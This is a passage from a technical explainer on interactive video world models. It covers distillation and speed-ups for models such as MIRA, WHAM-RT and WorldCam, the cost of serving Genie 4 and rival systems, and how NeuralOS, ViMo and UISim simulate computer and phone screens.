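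At this point the student is fast, but it has learned from a teacher that works in order and so suffers from exposure bias. Distribution matching brings the bidirectional model back as the standard. The student generates a whole clip $\tilde x$ from its own frames, and the procedure adds noise to the clip to get $\tilde x_t$. Two diffusion models then each estimate a direction in which to change the noisy clip. One, $s_{\text{real}}$, is a frozen bidirectional model, and its direction leads towards realistic video. The other, $s_{\text{fake}}$, keeps training on the student's clips, and its direction leads towards the student's typical output. The difference between the two determines how to change the student's parameters $\theta$:

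$$\text{gradient} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_{\text{real}}(\tilde x_t) - s_{\text{fake}}(\tilde x_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial \tilde x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many clips and noise levels. Training pushes the student away from outputs it produces too often, and stops when the two directions agree. In *minWM*, this stage took 200 training steps for Wan, after 4,000 for the first stage and 2,000 for the second.

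*LIVE* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists three weaknesses of this approach. It needs a bidirectional teacher that already responds to the user's actions, so a developer who wants a world model of one app has to train that teacher first. The student tends to concentrate on the teacher's most common outputs, which reduces variety. It also trains only on rollouts of a fixed length, so it can still break down in longer ones.

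Distillation can weaken control too. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) describes a five-billion-parameter world model that lost some picture quality and camera control when its developers cut the denoising steps. They added a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model generated several long rollouts, and two automatic scorers rated short clips from them for camera accuracy and visual quality. The developers kept the updates small because large ones can destabilize a model with so few steps.

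On five-second clips, the finished DreamX-World model scored 73.75 out of 100 for camera control, ahead of two larger open models, HY-WorldPlay 1.5 and LingBot-World. On 30-second clips it scored 62, the lowest of the three. A vision-language model also checked sampled frames for visible defects such as duplicated limbs or vanishing objects. DreamX-World's pass rate fell from 74% at five seconds to 17% at 30 seconds, and the other two models fell to 14% and 12%. DreamX-World's scores dropped on both measures even though its training included long rollouts.

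Huang, Ye and colleagues propose a way to train on rollouts without a teacher. Their model generates forward from real frames, then generates back to the starting point, with the rollout in reverse order and the camera movements reversed. The result can be compared with the real starting frames. Training begins with mostly real frames and gradually increases the share of generated ones.

They tested it on videos of camera movements through houses at 256 × 256. Over 200 frames, its average LPIPS distance from the real video was 0.42, compared with 0.50 for diffusion forcing and 0.55 for teacher forcing in the same network. They didn't compare it with methods that distil from an interactive teacher, because training a large one was beyond their computing budget. Their model uses 18 denoising steps, so the method reduces drift without cutting the number of steps. It may not carry over to software,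 because an action such as tapping "Send" has no obvious reverse, as a camera movement does.

### Drafting a frame and then correcting it

Another way to reduce computation is to run the large network once per frame and use a small one for the repeated passes. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues, 2026) applied this to WHAM, Microsoft's world model of the multiplayer combat game *Bleeding Edge*. The original WHAM represents each 300 × 180 frame as 540 tokens, each a code from a fixed dictionary of image pieces. It predicts them one at a time, so a single frame takes hundreds of passes through a large transformer.

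In the faster version, WHAM-RT, a 450-million-parameter network drafts all 540 tokens and condenses the past frames and controller actions into 512 summary tokens in one pass. A second network, half the size, then corrects the draft. It erases up to 55% of the tokens at random, predicts them again from the remaining ones and the summary, and repeats this five times with fewer erasures each time. WHAM-RT generates 17 frames per second on one H100, 79 times as many as WHAM.

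The summary tokens are essential, since removing them raised the FVD from 115 to 2,576 and barely changed the speed. Leaving out the corrections raised the speed to 21.7 frames per second and the FVD to 148.

WHAM-RT stays close to WHAM at first but falls behind over time. After 16 frames, WHAM-RT had an FVD of 57 and WHAM had 49. After 900 frames, or 90 seconds of play, WHAM-RT had 489 and WHAM had 244. Six expert raters also compared 11-second clips without knowing which model had made them. In 180 comparisons, they preferred WHAM 44% of the time and WHAM-RT 20%, and found no difference in the rest. These clips were too short to show most of the long-run decline.

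Stevenson and colleagues also trained WHAM-RT on 28 hours of play with one character, instead of about a year of play with all 13. Tested on that character, the narrower model did better, with an FVD of about 300 after 900 frames, compared with 489 for the model trained on all 13. The researchers had chosen the 28 hours to cover the map evenly, but a random 28 hours gave almost the same FVD.

### A window that rolls forward

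The techniques so far reduce the computation per frame, while a rolling context window stops it from growing as the rollout gets longer. The system drops the oldest frame from its cache each time it adds a new one. MIRA's window holds 20 latent frames, or two seconds of play, and WHAM-RT's holds nine frames, or less than a second.

A short window harms visual quality surprisingly little. Nam and colleagues varied how many recent latent frames their game model WorldCam could use. Its average visual quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.749 with one latent frame, 0.836 with four and 0.840 with eight. These scores don't test whether the model remembers anything.

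MIRA can keep its images stable while making errors in the state of the game. Image quality held steady for five minutes, the longest that Hu and colleagues measured, and they saw rollouts continue for hours. But in one five-second stretch the match clock read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53. In a version that generated only one player's view, cars that stayed off screen for longer than the window were often missing when the camera turned back. Goal replays also last longer than the window, so the rollout can stall partway through one.

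WorldCam restores some of what the window drops by retrieving old frames. Nam and colleagues tested it on routes that doubled back, comparing pairs of frames from the same spot. Choosing old frames by camera position and direction gave a PSNR of 16.4 decibels, compared with 15.8 for random old frames and 15.2 for the most recent ones. These gains are modest, and the training videos contained no other players or moving objects. In a busier scene, an old frame might show things that have since changed.

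Retrieved frames also bring back exposure bias, because they are themselves generated and contain errors. *DreamX-World 1.0* adds errors to the retrieved frames during training so that the model learns not to rely on them too heavily.

### Latents that are easier to predict

A more compact image latent speeds up generation by reducing the number of tokens, and a more predictable one can speed it up by reducing the number of denoising steps needed.

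Each Wan token covers 16 × 16 pixels and four video frames. Each MIRA token covers 32 × 32 pixels and two frames, which halves the number of tokens for the same video. Because its tokens span only two frames, MIRA can respond to input ten times a second at 20 frames per second, where Wan's compression would allow five. Hu and colleagues tested a version with twice as many latent frames. Its autoencoder rebuilt real video slightly better, with a PSNR of 30.6 instead of 29.7, but the generated video was no better, with an FVD of 166 instead of 163.

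A latent that preserves more detail can make generation worse. MIRA's encoder uses DINOv3, an image network that learned general visual features without labels. Hu and colleagues left DINOv3 unchanged and trained only a layer that compresses its features and a decoder that turns them back into video. When they trained the whole encoder from scratch, it reconstructed real video more accurately, with a PSNR of 32.2, but the world model built on it had an FVD of 375, more than twice that of the DINOv3 version, and drifted 1.7 times as much over five minutes. They attribute this to DINOv3 giving similar scenes similar latents, so that a slightly wrong prediction still represents a plausible scene.

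When the same kind of transformer generated pixels directly, without a latent, the FVD rose to between 961 and 1,456, and the picture broke down into warped texture within a second. This is evidence against only two recipes in one game. PixVid, the model from *Back to Pixels*, also generates pixels directly and suggests that other recipes can work.

DINOv3 differs from an ordinary encoder in its training data and size as well as its objective, so these tests can't show whether predictability itself helps. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) tested predictability separately from the amount of detail. They continued training the autoencoder of FLUX.1, an image generator, on videos of robot arms in four ways. One version learned only to rebuild frames. Each of the other three also learned to predict either the next latent, the next frame's pixels, or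 which of several latents came next. They trained all four versions to the same reconstruction error, then trained the same world model on each, so any difference in the results would come from how the latents were organised and not from how much of the picture they kept.

Predicting the next latent worked best, and it helped most in difficult conditions. Compared with the version that only rebuilt frames, it reduced the squared pixel error of the world model's predictions by:

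- 3% with ten denoising steps on familiar kinds of scene
- 10% at the end of long rollouts
- 14% on robot setups that it hadn't trained on
- 22.5% with only two denoising steps

Predicting the next frame's pixels barely helped. To reach the same reconstruction error, the best version needed about 35 times as many training updates as the autoencoder trained only to reconstruct frames. Predictable latents tend to discard detail, and the autoencoder has to relearn how to keep it.

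Their remedy is a decoder that also receives an earlier frame. The decoder can copy the table and background from that frame, so the latent only has to carry what has changed. With the same amount of training, this cut reconstruction error by 17% to 25%. The researchers then combined this decoder with either latent prediction or inverse dynamics, in which the autoencoder learns to infer the robot's action from two successive latents. With two denoising steps, both combinations were closer to the real video on LPIPS than the standard approach was with ten. On squared pixel error, only the combination with inverse dynamics was closer.

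All these tests used robot videos, where the camera is still and little changes between frames. A phone screen also changes little when the user taps "Send", but when a tap opens a different app, the old screenshot contains almost nothing worth copying.

### Chunks or single frames

The number of frames a model generates at once affects both speed and responsiveness. Nam and colleagues compared WorldCam with three other interactive video models, Yume, GameCraft and Matrix-Game 2.0, at 832 × 480 on one H100. The last column is calculated from their timings.

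| Model | Denoising steps per chunk | Frames per chunk | Time per chunk | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yume | 4 | 32 | 2.91 s | 11.0 |
| GameCraft | 8 | 33 | 109.4 s | 0.3 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 3 | 12 | 3.09 s | 3.9 |
| WorldCam | 8 | 4 | 4.17 s | 1.0 |

Yume produces frames fastest, but before it starts it needs the actions for all 32 frames, which is 1.6 seconds of key presses at 20 frames per second. WorldCam makes four frames at a time and has the shortest time per denoising step, 0.52 seconds, but it produces about one frame per second. The four systems use different networks, so the table can't isolate the effect of chunk size. The serving tests by Huang, Zhang and colleagues are better evidence for that effect because they varied chunk size on a single Wan model.

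WorldCam also has a longer input delay than its four-frame chunk size implies. The model works on eight latent frames at once, each noisier than the one before it. After every eight denoising steps, the oldest is finished and a new one of pure noise is added at the end, so each latent frame goes through eight rounds of denoising. If a key press affects only the newest latent frame, its effect takes about 33 seconds to reach the screen at the measured speed. Nam and colleagues didn't use distillation, which they suggest could make the model fast enough for real time.

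### One system from key press to picture

The full version of MIRA has five billion parameters and combines most of these techniques. It generates two-on-two matches and draws the views of all four players. It runs on one Nvidia B200, and people can play it in a web browser.

A session begins with a short clip of the real game, which fills the window of 20 latent frames. From then on, the system repeats the same cycle ten times a second:

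1. It collects the players' latest key presses and adds a new latent frame of pure noise to the window.
2. The transformer removes the noise in a few steps, using the key presses and the cached past.
3. The decoder turns the result into two video frames for each player, using the three latest latent frames to keep the motion smooth.
4. The system compresses the frames as JPEG images and puts them in a short queue, which releases them at an even pace.

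The time from the start of the transformer's update to the end of decoding is about 70 milliseconds (ms). Two frames last 100 ms at 20 frames per second, which leaves 30 ms to absorb irregular delays. A key press waits an average of 50 ms for the next cycle, and the 70 ms of computing brings the delay to about 120 ms. The queue and the internet connection add more.

Much of the speed comes from using few tokens. In Hu and colleagues' tests of the autoencoder, each player's view was 512 × 288 pixels and took 144 tokens, so four views took 576 tokens per latent frame. At MIRA's 20 frames per second, one second of its four views takes 5,760 tokens, while one second of 1280 × 720 video would take 18,000 with Wan's compression.

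MIRA also splits attention into two steps. A token first attends to all the tokens in its own latent frame, then to those at the same position in earlier frames. For 576 new tokens and a window of 20 latent frames, this takes about 343,000 comparisons per layer, compared with 6.6 million if each new token attended to the whole window. But a token can't attend directly to other positions in earlier frames, so information about where a moving ball was a second ago has to pass through several layers.

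To cut the denoising steps, Hu and colleagues used a form of distillation that needs no separate teacher. The model learns to take steps of any size, and one large step has to match two steps of half the size:

$$v(z_s, s, t-s) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,v(z_s, s, u-s) + v(\hat z_u, u, t-u)\,\big]$$

Here $v$ is the average direction the model predicts over a step, given the noisy latent, its current noise level and the step size. The large step runs from noise level $s$ to $t$, with $u$ halfway between, and $\hat z_u$ is where the first half-step ends. In tests with a one-billion-parameter model, using this method for 10% of training updates gave better results than the ordinary method at every number of steps, and the gains were largest with few steps.

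The trade-off for this speed is a narrow simulated world. MIRA trained on 10,000 hours of matches in three arenas, with copies of a single bot driving every car. The bot almost never stops, so in MIRA a ball left alone tends to start rolling towards a goal. In about forty minutes of human play, the car boosted around 80 times and jumped around 30 times when nobody had pressed the key.

### What the frame rate leaves out

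Published frame rates describe very different amounts of picture. The table sets speed beside resolution and the range of scenes.

| System | Speed | Hardware | Picture size | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 20 frames/s | One B200 | Four views, 512 × 288 each in the autoencoder tests | One game, three arenas |
| WHAM-RT | 17 frames/s | One H100 | 300 × 180 | One map of one game |
| WorldCam | About 1 frame/s | One H100 | 832 × 480 | Three shooters, nothing moving |
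| DreamX-World | Up to 16 frames/s | Eight RTX 5090s | Not stated with the speed | Realistic, game-like and stylised scenes |

DreamX-World covers by far the widest range of scenes, but it needs eight GPUs. It also saves computation by storing numbers at lower precision, skipping parts of the transformer when two successive denoising steps barely differ, and using a decoder with 75% of its network removed. It decodes one chunk while it denoises the next, which raises the frame rate but doesn't shorten the wait for any particular chunk. Computing the camera-control part of attention on a coarser grid, with 4,096 tokens instead of 18,480, cut the time to generate a five-second clip at 1280 × 720 from 80 seconds to 59 on eight Nvidia H20 chips. The score for camera control hardly changed.

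WHAM-RT's 17 frames together contain about 0.9 million pixels. A single 1080 × 2400 phone screenshot has 2.6 million, and a blurred letter in it matters more than a blurred wall in a game.

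## What does it cost to train and run these models?

Companies publish the price customers pay for a generated minute, but seldom what it costs the developer in chips, electricity, staff and a share of the training bill. Anyone estimating that cost has to work from the hardware speeds that researchers report.

### The price of a minute

Google now sells access to Genie 4 in two ways. On 18 November 2026, Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, announced it for eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. Developers got access a day later, and Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) describes 1280 × 720 worlds with sound and real-time controls. The developer price appears in 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix that cites Google's official pricing. Google charges \$17.50 per million output tokens and counts 240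 tokens per frame, at 24 frames per second:

$$240 \times 24 \times \frac{17.50}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.10 \text{ dollars per second}$$

This comes to \$6.05 a minute, or \$363 an hour. The text and reference images that start a world cost only \$1.50 per million tokens.

Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Google's prices for ordinary video, which the viewer can't steer. The table converts them to a price per minute of 1280 × 720 video with sound.

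| Model | What the customer gets | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | Finished clips | \$24.00 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | Finished clips | \$6.00 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | Finished clips | \$3.00 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Finished clips | \$6.08 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Finished clips | \$4.17 |
| Genie 4 | A world that responds to the keyboard | \$6.05 |

Genie 4 and Gemini Omni Flash have the same price per token, and their token counts differ by only 32 per second, so Google charges nothing extra for letting the user steer. The matching price suggests that Google set Genie 4's price to fit its product range, because a price based on serving costs would be unlikely to be the same.

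Another live product on the list, Gemini 3.8 Live, is a model for spoken conversation that can show a talking figure as it answers. Google charges \$1 per million tokens for the figure's video and counts 6,192 tokens per second, which comes to about 37 cents a minute, a sixteenth of Genie 4's price. The video is free while the figure is listening. A talking figure is probably easier to generate than a world the user can walk through, but we can't tell from the prices how much of the gap this explains.

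Price also follows computing only loosely as pictures get larger. For Gemini Omni Flash, a second of 4K video costs three times as much as a second at 1280 × 720, though it has nine times as many pixels. Delavande and colleagues found that time rose with the square of the picture area, so nine times the pixels would take about 81 times as long. Google may avoid that by generating a smaller video and enlarging it, since the 4K price is exactly the price of the smaller video plus Google's separate charge for enlarging.

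### A thousand hours of practice

Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to practise for 1,000 hours inside Genie 4. At list price the output alone costs about \$363,000.

Usage limits matter as much as price. Genie 4 has no free tier, and a session lasts at most 120 seconds, so 1,000 hours takes at least 30,000 sessions. 凤凰网 lists the limits for three paid tiers. The last column assumes that each session lasts the full 120 seconds and counts as one request.

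| Tier | Simultaneous sessions | Requests per day | Days needed for 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 600 |
| 2 | 5 | 250 | 120 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 30 |

Without the daily limit, ten simultaneous sessions on the top tier could produce 1,000 hours in just over four days. The picture is most coherent in the first 45 to 90 seconds of a session. An agent that practised only in the first 45 seconds of each session would need 80,000 sessions, which would take 80 days on the top tier and cost the same \$363,000. Closing the web page doesn't stop the charges. The developer's program has to end the session, and one left running to the cap costs \$12.10.

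Developers pay for some output that the agent may not need. They can't change the frame rate, so an agent that makes ten decisions a second uses only ten of the 24 frames they pay for. The picture is always in 16:9 landscape format, so a phone screen of 1080 × 2400 pixels would fill only a quarter of it, and the developer would also pay for the unused three quarters.

A company that owned such a model could lower the frame rate and shrink the picture. It would also avoid paying for Google's profit and training costs, but it would still have to pay for chips, electricity, engineers and its own training. For two biology models, Google Cloud charges for the machine and adds a separate access fee of \$2 per GPU-hour for AlphaFold 3 or \$15 for AlphaGenome. Genie 4's reported price doesn't separate access from computing.

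Published speeds give a rough idea of the chip cost alone. The table assumes that a data-centre GPU costs \$4 an hour, a round figure chosen for illustration, and that WorldCam's video plays at 20 frames per second.

| System | Chip-hours per hour of video | Chip cost of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| WHAM-RT, 300 × 180 | 0.6 | \$2,400 |
| MIRA, four players' views | 1 | \$4,000 |
| WorldCam, 832 × 480 | 21 | \$84,000 |
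| Wan 2.1 (1.3 billion parameters), 50 steps, not interactive | 80 | \$320,000 |

None of these systems does what Genie 4 does, and WHAM-RT and MIRA each cover only one game, at low resolution. But the table shows how much the techniques for faster generation reduce costs. Without them, Wan costs 80 times as much per hour as MIRA, even though MIRA has nearly four times as many parameters and generates four views.

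Conventional software is cheaper still. If a computer that can run one Android emulator rents for 20 cents an hour, a minute costs a third of a cent and 1,000 hours cost \$200. Genie 4's list price is about 1,800 times as much. A modern 3D game also needs a graphics chip, and if that machine rents for \$1 an hour, Genie 4 would cost about 360 times as much. A game engine can often run faster than real time when nobody is watching, which would widen the gap.

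### Why a session ties up hardware

A request for an ordinary clip can wait in a queue until a chip is free. For its image model Nano Banana 2.1, Google Cloud charges half the standard price for requests that can wait and 1.8 times the standard price for priority requests.

Each frame depends on the player's key presses, so the model can't generate frames in advance. It has to produce each one when the player needs it, for as long as the session lasts, and the session's KV cache stays in the chip's memory the whole time.

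Whether several players can share a chip depends on how much of its time each one uses. MIRA computes for about 70 of every 100 milliseconds, which leaves too little time for a second match. FastFrames needs 36 milliseconds to make four frames, which last 250 milliseconds at 16 frames per second. On timing alone, one chip could serve six players, if their caches fit in memory. Sharing would lower the cost per player, but if all six pressed a key at once, the last would wait 216 milliseconds for a response instead of 36, losing some of the responsiveness that FastFrames was built to provide.

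News reports on Project Genie, Google's app for exploring these worlds, said that each session has a chip to itself. When the app opened to subscribers in January 2026 with the earlier Genie 3, sessions stopped after 60 seconds, so one chip could serve at most 60 people an hour. A Gizmodo journalist inferred that the cap was due to the processing power that such worlds need. The subscription cost \$250 a month at the time and included Google's other AI services. The same amount would buy 41 minutes of Genie 4 at the developer price.

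A company can generate finished video clips wherever chips are idle, but it has to run interactive sessions near the players, where demand rises and falls with the time of day. Google serves Genie 4 to developers only from data centres in the United States, and 凤凰网 reports that control becomes noticeably jerky when a signal's round trip takes more than 150 milliseconds.

These factors fit into a simple formula for the cost of an hour of play:

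$$\text{cost per hour} = \frac{F}{H} + \frac{k\,r}{u}$$

An hour of play costs $F/H + kr/u$, where $F$ is the cost of training the model, $H$ is the number of hours of play it generates before its developer retires it, $k$ is the number of chips a session occupies, $r$ is the hourly cost of a chip, and $u$ is the share of the time that players keep the chips occupied. With one chip per session at \$4 an hour and chips in use half the time, the chips cost \$8 per hour of play. Genie 4's price of \$363 an hour would rent about 90 chips at \$4 each. If a session needs only one chip, most of the price pays for something other than the chip's time. But the reports of one chip per session concerned the earlier product, and Genie 4 might need more hardware.

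### One picture per tap

After the user taps "Send", an agent needs one prediction of the next screen and no more until the next tap. A developer modeling a software interface could therefore buy single images instead of continuous video at 24 frames a second.

Nano Banana 2.1 costs about 5 cents for a picture of up to roughly four million pixels, enough for a full phone screenshot. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a Google model that writes text and code, costs \$7.50 per million output tokens. The table compares their costs for an agent that taps once every five seconds, or 720,000 times in 1,000 hours. The table assumes 2,000 tokens for a page of HTML, 20 for a description of the change, and 1,120 for reading the current screenshot, the same number Nano Banana 2.1 uses for an input picture.

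| Prediction | Price per tap | Price of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 5.2 cents | \$37,500 |
| HTML | 1.7 cents | \$12,000 |
| Description of the change | 0.18 cents | \$1,300 |

A picture costs about 28 times as much as a short description, a much smaller gap than the one in token passes. Most of the description's price is for reading the current screen. Google also charges for any reasoning a model writes before answering, and 500 tokens of reasoning would triple the description's price.

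Buying screenshots one at a time costs about a tenth as much as 1,000 hours of Genie 4. Running the real app in an emulator, at 20 cents an hour, would still cost less than any of the three predictions. A predicted screen is therefore worth the extra cost only if it offers something the emulator can't, such as a preview of an action that the user couldn't undo.

### Training

Training is the fixed cost $F$, so the amount it adds to the cost of an hour of play depends on how much the model is used. For example, the new decoder for FastFrames was meant to save computing later, but it first had to be trained in two stages. The first stage ran for a week on 32 GPUs and took about 5,400 GPU-hours, or \$21,500 at \$4 per GPU-hour.

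The decoder saves 146 milliseconds of chip time for every four frames. If the training chips were about as fast as the chip that runs the model, the savings would equal the chip time used in the first training stage after about 130 million sets of four frames, or 9,200 hours of video at 16 frames per second. A service with many users would reach that quickly, but a research group that generates a few hundred hours would gain only the faster response. Each new model needs its own decoder, so the same calculation applies to each one.

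Developers who start from an existing video generator avoid the largest part of training, which is learning what video looks like in general. They still need recordings that teach the model how actions change the picture, and the amount depends on how much the world contains. MIRA used 10,000 hours of recordings, and the full WHAM-RT used roughly 8,800. The one-character version of WHAM-RT needed only 28 hours and did better on that character than the full model.

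Bots can collect this data cheaply. A hundred copies of a game could record 10,000 hours in just over four days. Buying the same amount from Genie 4 would cost about \$3.6 million, not including training. Human play is slower to collect, but the 28-hour result suggests that a developer who needs only a narrow world can do without most of it.

### Electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running these models. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. A five-second clip from the smaller Wan model takes 410 seconds to generate on that chip with 50 steps and guidance, which uses at most about 80 watt-hours. Four steps without guidance would need a twenty-fifth of the network runs, so the clip would use about 3 watt-hours, plus a little for decoding.

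MIRA's B200 draws up to about 1,000 watts, or 17 watt-hours for each minute of a four-player match. Running it for a thousand hours would use at most 1,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost \$100 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with \$4,000 to rent the chip. These figures assume the chip's maximum rated power and leave out cooling, memory and the rest of the computer. Even if those doubled the total, electricity would cost only 5% as much as the rent.

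## How do models simulate a computer screen, and why are screens hard to generate?

NeuralOS simulates a desktop computer in the way GameNGen simulates DOOM. The user moves a mouse and types, and a neural network draws each new screen, with no operating system or applications running underneath. Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained it on recordings of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The simulated desktop has four items to open: the home folder, the trash, a terminal for typed commands and the Firefox browser.

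### Inside NeuralOS

Each frame is 512 × 384 pixels. An autoencoder shrinks it to a grid of 64 × 48 cells with 16 numbers in each, and NeuralOS does the rest of its work on that grid. For every frame, it repeats the same steps:

1. A recurrent network takes in the cursor's position, the mouse buttons and the keys, and updates its running memory.
2. The recurrent network attends to the previous frame, which shows, for example, whether Firefox has finished opening.
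3. A diffusion model, the renderer, receives the recurrent network's output and a map of the cursor's position, and draws the new frame in two denoising steps.
4. The decoder turns the result into pixels.

The recurrent network has 2.2 billion parameters and the renderer 263 million, so most of the system's capacity goes into tracking what has happened. Rivard and colleagues first tried a transformer to do this tracking, but its memory use grew with every frame until it no longer fit on a GPU. A recurrent network of similar size used 12 gigabytes however long the session lasted.

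The cursor map solves a problem of scale. Each cell of the grid covers 8 × 8 pixels, so marking the cell that contains the cursor would lose its exact position. NeuralOS instead gives the cell in column $i$ and row $j$ the value

$$M(i,j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(i - x/8)^2 + (j - y/8)^2}{2}\right)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the cursor's position in pixels. The values form a soft spot spread over neighbouring cells, and their relative sizes show where the cursor is. At $x = 100$, which is 12.5 on the grid, columns 12 and 13 get equal values. If the cursor moves two pixels to the right, column 13 gets the larger one.

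### Recording and training

Rivard and colleagues ran 64 copies of Ubuntu in parallel and recorded about 122,000 sessions of 30 seconds each, or roughly 1,000 hours. An AI agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced about 2,000 of the sessions by working through the buttons and icons it could find. The other 120,000 consist of random mouse movements, clicks and key presses.

The random sessions correct an error that the model learns from the agent's sessions. An agent that moves the cursor to a window's close button nearly always clicks it, so a model trained only on the agent's sessions closed the window as soon as the cursor arrived, without a click. In random sessions, the cursor often passes over the button without a click. But random input rarely produces a double-click, so the researchers had to add those deliberately.

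Training had four stages:

1. The recurrent network learned on its own to predict the next frame. When the researchers skipped this stage, the renderer ignored the recurrent network, which then learned very little. Its predictions at this stage are blurry averages.
2. The two networks trained together, and the renderer learned to produce a sharp picture.
3. In 5% of cases, training replaced the latest real frame with one that the model had generated, to reduce drift.
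4. The training sequences grew from 32 frames to 64.

The work took about four months and 23,000 GPU-hours, which would cost \$92,000 at the \$4 an hour assumed earlier.

### What NeuralOS gets right and wrong

NeuralOS generates 18 frames per second on one H100. On average, it misplaces the cursor by 1.6 pixels horizontally and 1.4 vertically. An earlier version, which had no cursor map, missed by 130 and 96 pixels, not much better than placing the cursor at random. That version had also trained for less time, so the map may not explain the whole improvement.

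NeuralOS opens and closes its four main items reliably. Rivard and colleagues generated 150 sequences with varied mouse paths and compared the screens after each opening and closing with real ones. The typical pixel error was about 2% of the full range or less, except when Firefox opened, where it was about 5%. They also ran a broader test, using ten examples of each of 73 types of large change found in their recordings, such as a particular menu appearing. NeuralOS produced the right type of change 37.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for always giving the same answer. Some of the misses are only differences in timing, such as a window closing a few frames later than in the recording.

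NeuralOS is weakest at typing, and often fails to show the characters a user types into the terminal. Even so, people who compared clips of up to 20 seconds with recordings of the real desktop picked out the real one only slightly more often than chance. The clips came from ordinary use of an online demo, and most frames in such sessions show little more than a moving cursor.

NeuralOS can also learn to simulate software that was never installed on the recorded computers. The researchers pasted a DOOM icon onto screenshots of the desktop and spliced in recordings of the game, and the model learned to launch, play and close DOOM.

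### One wrong letter

If a model blurs a digit in a bank balance, the user can't tell which digit it is. On the simulated Ubuntu desktop, the counter showing free disk space kept changing for no reason. Rivard and colleagues ran one version of their human test with the bottom 40 pixels cropped off, so that participants couldn't use this flaw to identify the simulation.

Screens are hard to generate partly because compression can blur small text before generation starts. *Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Wan 2.1's autoencoder compresses and rebuilds pictures of a terminal. Text 13 pixels high stayed sharp, and the PSNR was 40.8 decibels, far above GameNGen's 29.4. Text 6 pixels high blurred even where the PSNR stayed high. The autoencoder compresses each 8 × 8 block of pixels together, so at the smaller size one block holds parts of several letters.

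Generated text can be legible but wrong. Zhuge and colleagues trained Wan 2.1 on about 1,100 hours of public terminal recordings, and separately on cleaner scripted ones. The models drew convincing terminals and could follow short sequences of commands, but they scored only 4% on tests of symbolic tasks such as arithmetic. Rewriting the prompts raised accuracy to 83% without changing the network. The researchers conclude that such models are good at drawing what a prompt specifies but poor at working out the answer themselves.

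### ViMo: drawing the screen and writing the words separately

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ViMo*, avoid the problem by giving the words to a language model. When they trained a diffusion model to draw whole phone screens, the graphics looked plausible but small text came out distorted, since an error of a few pixels can make a letter unreadable. Their system works in five steps:

1. Text-recognition software finds the words on the current screenshot and covers each piece of text with a white box that has a black border. Fixed text, such as the letters on a keyboard, stays in the picture.
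2. A diffusion model adapted from Stable Diffusion takes the covered screenshot and a description of the action, such as "click the plus icon". It draws the next screen, with empty boxes wherever text belongs.
3. A conventional program finds the boxes by their colour and shape, and numbers them.
4. A language model picks out the boxes whose text the action leaves unchanged, and ViMo copies those from the old screenshot. For the others, it works out the role of each box and writes the text.
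5. The program prints the words in black or white, whichever contrasts better with the background, in the largest font that fits.

In the messaging example, the diffusion model would draw a new bubble with an empty box inside. The language model would fill in "On my way", which it can read in the text box on the old screenshot.

Luo and colleagues trained the diffusion model on screens from 19 apps. They compared ViMo with the diffusion model that drew the whole screen and with a general-purpose language model that wrote each screen as HTML. A language model judged whether each screen showed the result of the action and contained what the user would need for the next step. Then 70 people answered similar questions about 20 screens from each system. The table gives the percentage of favourable answers.

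| System | Shows the action's result: judge | Shows the action's result: people | Usable for the next step: judge | Usable for the next step: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML from a general language model | 86 | 11 | 63 | 9 |
| Diffusion model draws everything | 64 | 59 | 70 | 53 |
| ViMo | 75 | 91 | 79 | 85 |

The judge and the people disagree strongly about the HTML screens. Luo and colleagues suggest that people found them unrealistic or incoherent. The judge may have been more lenient because the right words appeared somewhere on the screen. The people's percentages are rough, with only 20 screens per system, but the small sample can't explain the difference between 11% and 91%.

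ViMo is slow. On a V100, an older data-centre GPU, it takes about 8 seconds to draw the screen and about 30 to fill in the words. It also fails when the diffusion model draws a box badly, because the program then can't recognise the box as a place for text.

A language model trained to write screens as code can do much better than the general one in that comparison. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, by Koh, Han and colleagues, presents gWorld, which writes code for a browser to render and so doesn't have to draw letters itself. The paper reports that gWorld runs 291 times as fast as ViMo. Automatic judges found that the version with 8 billion parameters followed the action 75% of the time, averaged over six sets of phone screens, compared with 13% for Qwen-Image-Edit, an image generator with 20 billion parameters.

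### UISim: predicting the layout first

*UISim* (Xiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also splits the work, but its diffusion model still draws the letters. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters takes the current phone screen and a description of the action, and writes a plan of the next screen that lists each element's name, description and position. The diffusion model then draws a screen to match.

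Splitting the prediction into planning and drawing makes training data easier to collect. To learn both at once, a model needs recordings of a screen, an action and the screen that followed, which are scarce and often messy. The drawing half only needs screenshots with their layouts, which software can label automatically. Xiang and colleagues trained the planning half on about 28,000 recorded transitions and the drawing half on a large separate collection.

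The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, as FVD does for videos, and a lower score is better. UISim scored 61.6, and two models that went straight from screen and action to picture scored 98.4 and 99.5. UISim's pictures look more like real phone screens, but FID, like FVD, doesn't measure whether a picture matches the action. Some of the gap might also come from the extra pictures used to train UISim's drawing model, since the other two models trained only on the recorded transitions after their general video training.

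### One tap can replace everything

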